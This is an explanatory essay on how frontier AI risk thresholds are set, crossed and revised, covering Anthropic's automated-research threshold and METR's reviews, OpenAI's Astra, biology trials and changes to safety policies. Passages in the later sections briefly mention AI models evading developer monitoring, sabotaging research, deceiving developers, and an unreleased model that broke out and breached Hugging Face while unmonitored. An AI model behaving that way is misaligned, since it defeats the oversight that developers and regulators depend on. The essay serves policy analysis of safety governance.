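The estimated chance of a theft rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 per cent. Some months later, email providers introduce filters that halve the chance of a theft whether or not the model writes at expert level.

| Stage (all numbers invented) | Chance the model writes at expert level | Yearly chance of the theft | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
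| Before the trial | 20% | 2.8% | Medium |
| After the trial | 60% | 6.4% | High |
| After the new filters | 60% | 3.2% | Medium |

The model moved up and down the tiers although neither it nor the tiers had changed. The new filters also give the company a reason to revise its capability threshold. They cut the risk from a model certain to write at expert level from 10 per cent, well inside the high tier, to 5 per cent, at the tier's edge.

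### When the estimate spans several tiers

The 10 per cent is the least reliable number in the example, because nobody has seen enough thefts of this kind to measure it. If experts' guesses range from 3 to 30 per cent, the estimate after the trial could be from 2.2 to 18.4 per cent. The model might then belong in the medium, high or intolerable tier, so the company would have learned little about which safeguards it needs.

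Caputo and colleagues answer that developers should add a safety buffer below each threshold, wider where measurement is poor or the danger is severe. In the example, a buffer that allowed for a threefold error would lower the start of the intolerable tier from 15 per cent to 5. The model at 6.4 per cent would then count as intolerable, and the company would have a strong reason to pay for better measurements. But with a buffer that wide, a model's tier depends largely on how well the company has measured its risk, so two equally dangerous models could be treated differently because researchers had studied one for longer.

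For dangers whose estimates have unacceptably large errors, Caputo and colleagues would replace the percentages with scenarios. The top tier would be a harmful scenario that had fully occurred, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. For loss of control, a lower tier might be a model that sometimes evades its developer's monitoring. If scenarios also proved unworkable, developers would go back to capability tiers. This is a sensible fallback, but it means the limit on harm is least useful for some of the dangers people fear most. The limit works better for cybersecurity, where organisations already report many incidents and small attacks are likely to appear before large ones.

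Jackson and colleagues also warn that people must review the network's structure as well as its numbers to keep it current, and that some of the evidence is biased. Security companies, for instance, may overstate the danger of phishing to increase demand for their products. There is also no standard method yet for turning a test score into a probability. A company that adopts this approach may revise its threshold less often, but it has to keep revising the underlying estimates.

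These smaller revisions can weaken a rule without changing its text. If an analyst in the example lowered the 10 per cent to 7, the estimate after the trial would fall from 6.4 to 4.6 per cent, and the model would return to the medium tier without any new defence. Koessler and colleagues recognise that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. For a biological attack, they suggest having different assessors judge each stage, from forming the idea to acquiring and releasing the agent, so that no single assessor controls the total. Regulators may also need to make their own estimates. A public log of changes to the important probabilities would also let outsiders ask what evidence justified lowering the figure to 7 per cent.

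Even an imprecise network can help a company decide which probability to research. Analysts can vary one probability at a time to see which has the greatest effect on the result. In the example, they would find that the chance of a theft with an expert-level model affects the result much more than the chance with a weaker one, so the company could spend its research budget on the first figure.

### No more than a year behind the best

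A law that covers the most advanced systems doesn't require an estimate of harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, and uses this definition to say which developers should undergo outside audits. It focuses on these systems because the newest ones are the least understood.

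The definition moves with the technology, so nobody has to rewrite it each time a better model appears. Several laws and policies pursue the same aim with different wording. The Biden order referred to "dual-use foundation models", and the EU refers to models with "systemic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that these terms are not synonymous. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, expects legal definitions to diverge further. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to consult industry and develop a dynamic definition based on the capabilities that create the relevant risks.

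A moving definition also drops models from the class while they are still as dangerous as before. Suppose the world's best model scores 60 on the tests and can guide an amateur through a serious network intrusion. Two months later a competitor scores 64. A year after that, the first model falls below the best score of a year earlier, so it leaves the class and its developer no longer has to submit it to an audit. An amateur can still get the same help from it, or more if programmers have built better tools around it.

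Removing the old model from the class would make sense if it added nothing to the danger from newer ones, which is the reasoning behind marginal-risk clauses in some company frameworks. But the newer models, which are still in the class, may have much stronger safeguards, and the old model's developer could have stopped maintaining its protections. A criminal would then have good reason to choose the old model. A better rule would let models enter the class by comparison with the frontier but leave only when someone had shown that the danger had fallen. The class would then keep growing, and auditors would have to spend part of their time on old systems.

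The size of the class also depends on the speed of progress. If the best score rises from 60 to 80 in a year, the class includes every system that scores at least 60. If it rises only from 80 to 81, a system must score at least 80 to be included. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. Competing systems that later caught up would enter the class and could remain in it for years, because its lower limit would hardly move. The number of regulated systems could therefore fall and then rise with little change in how dangerous any of them were.

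General tests also miss specialised systems. A model trained on biological data may be able to help design a pathogen but score poorly on a broad set of questions about law, history and programming. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular dangers, so that meeting any one of them would bring a system into scope. Those thresholds would need revision like any others.

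Companies may also find it hard to plan around a relative definition. A developer knows how much computation it will use, but whether its model will be within a year of the frontier depends on what its competitors release. Brundage and colleagues concede that cruder measures, such as computing power, revenue and spending, can be more predictable for companies and easier to administer. They also want any frontier threshold in an auditing requirement, including one based on a time lag, to be open to change.

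### Regulating the company

Much of the debate over AI law has been about whether to regulate models or the ways people use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on frontier AI should instead cover large developers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the paper, which Ball co-wrote before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

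The law could apply to every company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research. This test avoids several problems with compute thresholds. A company still spends the money if it moves its computing from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or trains ten medium-sized models instead of one large one. If a covered company distils a small model from a large one, both models belong to that company. Officials could take the figure from audited accounts, and companies would usually know well in advance whether the law would apply to them.

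The approach also suits duties that concern the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of a company's software, hardware and decision-making. Harm can arise from a model the company never releases. An inspector who examined only a released model would learn little about which employees could copy its weights, or about an unreleased model that staff used every day.

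An industry regulator could work on the same basis. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier AI developers. Developers could appeal against its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. It could revise technical standards without changing its membership, although someone would still have to define "frontier developer".

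Size is a useful guide only while capable models are expensive to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators have been able to identify frontier companies because large-scale training takes huge amounts of scarce computing power and energy.

A size threshold can also leave out a small firm with a dangerous model. A company with 20 employees could take a freely available model, spend $2 million training it further on virus research, and release a system that can help make a virus more contagious. It would be far below the $1 billion threshold. A retailer that spends $2 billion a year on software to recommend products would be above it, even if none of its systems could help anyone make a weapon. The time the retailer would lose to paperwork is a much smaller harm than the catastrophe the small firm could cause without breaking the law.

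A legislature could add a rule for small developers whose models have certain dangerous capabilities. This would close the gap in the law, but an agency would have to find those firms and test their models. A size threshold was supposed to avoid that work, which would increase as training became cheaper.

Research spending is a better test than revenue, which some statutes use. A well-funded laboratory can build a powerful model before it sells anything, while a company that resells other developers' models may earn a lot without training one. Officials would have to revise either figure over time, although probably less often than a compute threshold. If computing power keeps getting cheaper at the recent rate, a company just below the $1 billion line could buy eight times as much of it after six years. Inflation and the growth of the industry would meanwhile push more companies above the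 line.

### Matching the anchor to the duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises policymakers to state the outcome they want and then design a threshold to fit it. A threshold might determine which companies must disclose information, undergo outside assessment or report harmful incidents, and a single measure is unlikely to suit all three purposes.

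This advice supports using the three proposals together. Company size is a suitable basis for duties to protect model weights, publish safety practices and shield whistleblowers, because these concern how an organisation behaves. Distance from the frontier is a suitable basis for requiring outside testing, because evaluators know least about the newest systems. A limit on harm is the best basis for deciding whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards, at least where there is enough evidence to estimate the harm. Incident reports, which Bommasani and colleagues also recommend collecting, would improve those estimates.

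Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace the measure as well as update its value, a power that matters for every anchor. If cheap training methods made spending a poor guide to capability, lowering the limit from $1 billion to $500 million would bring in more large companies but still miss a firm that built a capable model for $2 million. They also warn that early choices in regulation tend to shape later ones, so a legislature should include the power to change the measure in the original law.

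| Anchor | What it holds constant | What makes it go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated harm | The accepted likelihood and severity of a harm | Old risk estimates, or a change in what society will accept |
| Distance from the frontier | A time lag behind the best systems | A change in the speed of progress, or old models that remain dangerous |
| Size of the developer | A sum of spending or revenue | Cheaper training, inflation and growth of the industry |
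| Capability | A stated ability | Better defences, new attackers and worn-out tests |
| Training compute | An amount of computation | Better algorithms and more computation after training |

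## Can anyone tell when a threshold has been crossed?

All of these anchors depend on someone noticing that a model or a company has crossed the threshold. Counting computation is fairly easy, but judging a capability or the likelihood of a harm is much harder. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether they had reached one of the most serious thresholds in their own frameworks. Anthropic first said it had not yet met its threshold for automated AI research, then said about three months later that it had. OpenAI took 25 days to decide that its Astra model had reached the highest level for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, developers installed stronger safeguards without settling whether their models had crossed the threshold.

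### Five wordings in 21 months

If AI models do much of the work of building better models, new abilities in biology or cyberattacks could arrive faster than anyone can test for them. Anthropic gave roughly this reason when it added a threshold for automated research in October 2024. It has reworded the threshold several times since.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
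| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate levels: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research, or can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Models can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI |
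| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped significantly |

The early wordings describe what a model can do, so evaluators could in principle give it research tasks and grade the results. The second route in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) concerns the pace of progress across many models. To decide whether the company has met it, someone has to measure that pace, estimate what it would have been without AI, and judge whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference. Only the actual pace can be measured, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have progressed without Claude.

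The April version also lets Anthropic declare the threshold met if it "observes or expects" the faster pace. This mattered in November.

### What twice the rate means

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate is a larger change than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold "effective scale-up". To progress at twice that rate, a company would have to fit two normal years into one, which means a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81x, rather than the 18x that simple doubling would suggest.

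If computation still grows only threefold in that year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to make up the rest. Doubling the researchers' productivity would probably fall far short. If it raised the yearly gain in efficiency from 3x to 4.5x, for example, the scale-up would be 13.5x. This is why Anthropic warns against confusing the two measures.

The July revision dealt with a case that the April wording had left unclear. Suppose a company progressed at 9x a year before AI contributed much. Chips then become scarce, and the company would manage only 3x without AI, but AI keeps it at 9x. One year at 9x equals two years at 3x, so AI is doubling the company's rate of progress. That might have crossed the threshold under the April wording, but it doesn't under the July wording, because the company is no faster than it used to be.

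Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models at an increasing speed. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out the help from AI, progress will most likely continue at the same steady pace. Anthropic therefore also changed a condition in the second route. The April version required only that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, while the July version required this to seem likely.

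That reasoning holds for a threshold about speed. But the company in the example now depends on AI for half of its progress, and its staff may no longer understand much of the research. If the chip shortage ended, its progress could speed up sharply within months. A threshold crossed only then would give little warning. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

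### What METR found

METR (2026) had already faulted Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk from automated research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence, but a developer cannot have it when deciding whether to release a model.

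By August, Anthropic still rated the risk "low" but with less conviction, because models had become too capable for its best task-based research tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a security blog. In the public report, Anthropic put the speed-up that AI gave its research at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted text was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

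METR read both versions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR used figures from the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a yearly scale-up of about 76x, compared with the 81x needed to cross the threshold, and no existing method can reliably tell the two apart. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

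In a wider investigation of the months after that, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. It concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95 per cent interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, comfortably includes the threshold of two.

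The cause was harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI. This makes it less clear than "twice as fast" suggests that the threshold was crossed, because the policy also requires the pace to be double what the company would have reached without AI.

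Suppose Anthropic's old rate of progress is 1 and its new rate is 2. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it, and 2 is only about 1.7 times that. If AI's share stayed the same, Anthropic would have to progress at nearly 2.7 times the old rate to double both the old rate and the rate it would have reached without AI. That is within METR's range but well above its central estimate. The calculation assumes that the contributions add up, which they may not, and Anthropic could choose a different baseline period. Two people could accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

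Some people disagreed, including Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself. From her reading of the report and the policy, she thought the company had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and finds the result unsurprising. He points out that the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR includes Anthropic's newest internal models. An outsider who tested only the public models would have concluded that the company was further from the threshold.

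Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they overestimated severalfold, the result supports Anthropic's warning that productivity and progress are different. It also shows how misleading a staff survey could be as the main test.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and to state where they rested on redacted material. This is much better than Anthropic assessing itself, but the public still has to trust METR.

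### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in a document for investors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its first public sale of shares, the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it amended the filing to say that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner, who compared the three versions, found that Anthropic had also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

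The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

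The two statements are compatible. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and the policy's second route allows both. Under that route, no single model has to cross the threshold on its own. A company could release ten models in a year, none able to replace its researchers, and still double its pace of progress because each model helped build the next.

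A company can sensibly base decisions about safeguards on what it expects to happen. Benchmark results show how fast research was going when the company built the models, often months earlier, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But forecasts are harder to check than results. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it kept METR from publishing material that included its forecasts for future models.

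The setting may also have mattered, because investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, which gives its lawyers a reason to warn early. Karnofsky had described the opposite pressure under the old safety policy, when admitting that a threshold had been crossed could have stopped development. Anthropic may have found it easier to declare the threshold crossed once doing so no longer required a pause.

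The determination also exposed a gap in the policy. The policy requires outside review of heavily redacted reports only for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the automated research threshold. In November Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met but declined to say that its newest public model had met it. Unless Anthropic identifies some other model that has, perhaps an internal one, it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply.

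Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic is supposed to carry out the plans it had set for that level. Two days after the filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" and had promised further reports. Although people had debated the threshold for two years, Zinner found no separate announcement of the crossing in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Astra and the Critical level

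OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks describes something a model does, so evaluators can test it more directly. A model reaches the Critical level if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

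On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model, and *Path to Astra* said the model could find and exploit such flaws. The change might reflect new test results or a decision that the existing results were enough. Outsiders can tell which only if a developer publishes its results with the dates it obtained them.

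Dangerous capabilities are comparatively easy to demonstrate in cybersecurity. Evaluators can build a copy of a protected system, let the model attack it and see within hours or days whether it got in. A working exploit proves that the model has the capability, but a failed attempt proves much less, because the model might succeed with better tools, more attempts or a different prompt. Evaluators therefore tend to report that they cannot rule out a capability before they can show that the model has it.

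Evaluators still have to interpret a threshold's wording. Suppose the threshold is breaking into "many" systems without help, and a model breaks into 4 of 20 copied systems. Whether four is "many" depends on how well protected the systems were and how closely they resembled real ones, so two honest evaluators could disagree. They would mostly agree if the model broke into 15. A vague threshold is hardest to apply to the first model that reaches it, when the decision matters most.

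### Biology, where evidence arrives late

Evaluators cannot test a biological weapon in this way, so they must rely on trials with harmless laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Together, their tasks resembled the main steps of producing a virus in a laboratory.

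About 5.2 per cent of the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without it, a difference of about one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, although chance could explain the gap. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have helped considerably or hindered slightly.

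The trial was large for laboratory work but too small to answer this question reliably. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, a trial with two groups of this size would reliably detect an effect only if AI raised that figure to about 22 per cent, according to a standard calculation. Karnofsky's example of a tripwire was a model that gives an amateur more than a 10 per cent chance of success, so a model could cross a line like that without the trial detecting it.

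The researchers also tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released stronger ones. The result is useful evidence that high scores on biology questions do not translate directly into success in the laboratory, but it cannot rule out that the models in use by the time of publication had crossed a threshold. A new trial would have the same problem unless it took much less time.

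Developers have responded by taking precautions before they have conclusive evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with its third-level protections. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Under this approach, developers act when they can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, which is easier to judge than whether it has crossed.

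The main downside of a false alarm is then the burden of the safeguards. This burden may be modest for a filter that blocks a narrow set of dangerous requests, though the filter will refuse some legitimate researchers' questions. It would be very large for a pause in development, which helps explain why companies have taken precautions mainly where the required response was manageable.

Safeguards that developers adopt as a precaution need to be tested as regularly as the models. Anthropic acted early on the threshold, but part of its protection was missing. In its August report, the company disclosed that it had taken 11 months to notice a gap in a classifier, a filter for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is.

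### When the tests run out

In all three cases, the older tests became less useful just as models approached the threshold. Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so highly on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. If one model scores 97 per cent and the next 99, the second may be slightly or vastly better, but the test has too few hard questions to show which.

METR intended its time horizon measure to stay useful for longer. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50 per cent of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Evaluators estimate it by giving models tasks that take people anything from minutes to many hours. They need tasks both shorter and longer than the model's time horizon. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the evaluators have to guess how far its ability extends beyond them.

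Suppose the suite has only five tasks longer than 16 hours. Completing three of them instead of two raises a model's success rate from 40 to 60 per cent, so a single lucky run can move the estimate across the 50 per cent mark. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

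Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but establishing the difficulty of a task that takes an expert a month requires a month of expert time, and several experts if the figure is to be dependable. A suite of cyber tasks, such as the one the UK AI Security Institute uses, also can't measure further improvement once models solve its hardest exercises. Evaluators can replace these exercises with larger simulated networks, but the results are then less comparable with those of older models.

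When a model saturates a test, the result is no longer evidence that the model is safe, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous either. Evaluators may be unable to support either conclusion for a long time. Anthropic was in that position with biology for at least nine months.

### Which views the cases support

The Astra case gives some support to fixed thresholds. OpenAI had described a dangerous ability in advance, and within a month of raising the possibility that a model had reached it, the company declared that one had. Automated research supports fixed thresholds much less, because Anthropic had to keep changing the definition as it learned what it was trying to detect. A precise threshold written in 2024 would probably have specified the wrong thing. Committing in advance to a response when a crossing is uncertain looks more promising. For example, a company could promise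 to apply the stronger safeguards once an outside evaluator finds a crossing plausible, and to keep them until the evaluator can rule it out.

Under that rule, METR's review would have triggered safeguards on 5 November without anyone having to decide whether 1.97 was close enough to two. The rule would also produce false alarms, so it suits protections that a developer can sustain for months.

The cases also support using safety arguments, which put the burden of proof on the developer when test results are no longer clear. But METR's May review shows that a developer can reach a sound conclusion from poor evidence, and a reader who saw only the conclusion would not have known the evidence was poor. Safety arguments therefore need a reviewer who has access to internal data and is free to publish reasons for disagreeing.

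A compute threshold would have been the easiest to apply, but it would have missed the change at Anthropic, where METR found that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computation. A regulator could still have used it to decide which company to examine. Limits on expected harm are hardest to apply in biology, where even a carefully run trial left the basic effect of AI on novices uncertain.

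Defining the regulated class by distance from the frontier is difficult when the best models are unreleased. Anthropic had three unreleased models that were better than anything the public had seen, so a regulator who looked only at released systems would have misplaced the frontier. Rules for large developers avoid this problem because they apply whether or not a company has shown anyone its best model. They also fit Anthropic's November determination unusually well, since it described the whole company's pace and left its newest public model below the threshold.

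## Do revisions weaken the thresholds?

The companies that write these thresholds also build the models the thresholds apply to. Critics accuse companies of loosening a threshold when one of their models comes close to it. The companies reply that they wrote the early versions before they understood the dangers, and that mistaken rules should change. Both can be true of the same policy, so each revision has to be judged separately.

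Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it publishes a changelog with reasons for most of the changes. It does not appear to have issued a tenth version by December 2026. In early November, it was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

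### Nine versions of one policy

An edit loosens a policy if a company could follow the new text while breaking the old one, and tightens it if the reverse is true. Some edits do both.

| Date and version | Change | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, 2.0 | Early self-replication becomes a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and no longer triggers third-level safeguards | At the levels first considered, the ability did not warrant them | Loosened |
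| October 2024, 2.0 | The longest interval between tests grows from three months to six | Frequent deadlines crowded out thorough testing | Loosened |
| October 2024, 2.0 | Informal estimates replace the sixfold buffer | Nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence | Loosened |
| October 2024, 2.0 | New threshold for models that significantly advance AI development | Progress could outpace testing | Tightened |
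| March 2025, 2.1 | New weapons threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than third-level safeguards | Tightened |
| March 2025, 2.1 | Anthropic drops the rule that it must define tests for the next level early | Capability thresholds do not come in neat levels | Loosened |
| May 2025, 2.2 | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | The dangers at that level depend little on theft by employees | Loosened |
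| February 2026, 3.0 | Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry, and adds Risk Reports | One developer cannot control the total risk | Loosened on safeguards, tightened on reporting |
| 2 April 2026, 3.1 | Clearer wording for automated research, and a statement that Anthropic may pause at any time | Readers had found the text unclear | Mostly clarified |
| 29 April 2026, 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog | Tightened |
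| May 2026, 3.3 | New wording for novel weapons | To match the feared danger more closely | Both |
| July 2026, 3.4 | The automated research threshold requires progress to be faster than before, as well as faster than it would be without AI | The threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration | Loosened |
| July 2026, 3.4 | At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, instead of all regularly cleared staff | Some details are too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company | Loosened |

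Seven of these thirteen edits only loosened the policy and three only tightened it. These totals depend on how one divides the edits, so they are a poor measure of the policy's overall strength. The content of the edits is more informative. Most of the loosening edits relaxed a duty that already applied to Anthropic or soon would. The three tightening edits added a threshold or a power of review, and a new threshold requires little of a company until a model comes near it.

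Anthropic extended the testing interval after missing a deadline. In a review of the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It explained that the extra days had allowed better testing and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. It is believable that the deadline was badly chosen, but a model can now accumulate twice as many months of improvements before Anthropic has to test it again, unless a large increase in effective compute triggers a test sooner.

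The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it attempt a task several times and keeping the best answer. Leaving these out can loosen a threshold even if its wording stays the same. Suppose the threshold is a 50 per cent success rate and a model succeeds in 30 per cent of single attempts. With three independent attempts at each task, it would succeed at least once about 66 per cent of the time, so it would be below the threshold in one test and above it in the other. Anthropic thought it had probably not underestimated its models by much, and began to track such gaps systematically.

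The March 2025 edits are harder to classify as a retreat. Anthropic was about to start using its third-level safeguards, and the old rule would have required it to have tests for the fourth level ready. It replaced that rule with a promise to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the same version also defined some of the next dangers, by describing a more serious weapons threshold and splitting the research threshold in two.

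Since April 2026, the Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request a review without waiting for Anthropic to judge a model highly capable. This power may matter more than its short changelog entry suggests, but the resulting review may be private.

### The insiders

The edit about employees best fits the critics' charge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from third-level security, meaning the company did not promise to stop them from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic widened the exclusion in version 2.2 to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

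Version 2.2 exempts third-level security from having to stop an expert engineer who decides alone to sell the weights, or an office worker whom a foreign government pressures into lending someone a badge. The old text made neither exception. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic switched on its third-level protections for the first time.

Anthropic called the edit minor and gave a substantive reason for it. Its third-level weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. For automated research, it feared sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

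The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable but incomplete. A developer can often fix a jailbreak within days but cannot recall weights that a thief has published. Even if theft is much less likely, its effects could last longer and reach more people. The changelog doesn't estimate the probability of either. It also cites no new finding about models or thieves, so Anthropic could have made the same argument when it first wrote the standard.

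Part of the edit may have settled an ambiguity, since Karnofsky later recalled that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled insiders. But Anthropic chose the interpretation that made the standard easier to meet, just before it began to apply.

### A weapon as bad as COVID-19

The May 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold is harder to judge because it loosened one part of the definition and tightened another. Under the previous wording, which Anthropic still used in April, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

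Under the new wording, the threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce human expertise. A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, must be able to use the model to carry out the whole project, from designing the agent to spreading it. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must now be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

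Two hypothetical models would get opposite results under the old and new definitions. The first greatly speeds up an expert team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a world-leading specialist to finish it. This model crosses the old threshold but not the new one. The second completely replaces the specialist, but only for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19. It crosses only the new threshold.

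Whether the revision helped Anthropic depends on which kind of model it had. A model that assists experts will probably arrive before one that can replace them, so the revision may have delayed when a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic could settle this by publishing whether the same model crosses the threshold under each definition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the revised weapons and research thresholds among the policy changes since the previous report. A finding that a model is below one of these thresholds can therefore mean something different from one report to the next.

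A fixed baseline makes the new wording harder to loosen unnoticed. Anthropic judges what a team could do without the model by imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release of a dangerous model in 2027 would not change the comparison.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk on cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower.

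The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework kept only two levels, High and Critical, and based them on what a model can do before safeguards. OpenAI may release a High model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. It is unclear whether this redefinition weakens the thresholds, because strong safeguards could also have lowered a model's rating under the old rules. Removing persuasion from the framework more clearly weakens it. OpenAI left persuasion to other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning, so high persuasiveness no longer triggers any of the framework's safeguards.

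In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin reports that OpenAI made the decision because it was concerned about Astra's cyber abilities and because an unreleased model had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had underestimated what the unreleased model could do, so it was not monitoring the model when it broke out.

OpenAI strengthened its protections as a model approached a threshold, before it had a new version of its framework. It began to require monitoring that samples every token, or piece of text, that its most capable models process during reinforcement learning. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20 per cent to the computation. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing Critical level to classify Astra, and it does not appear to have published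 the rewritten framework by December 2026.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version recommended a security level for each capability threshold and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. The September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking a similar danger, persuasion, months earlier.

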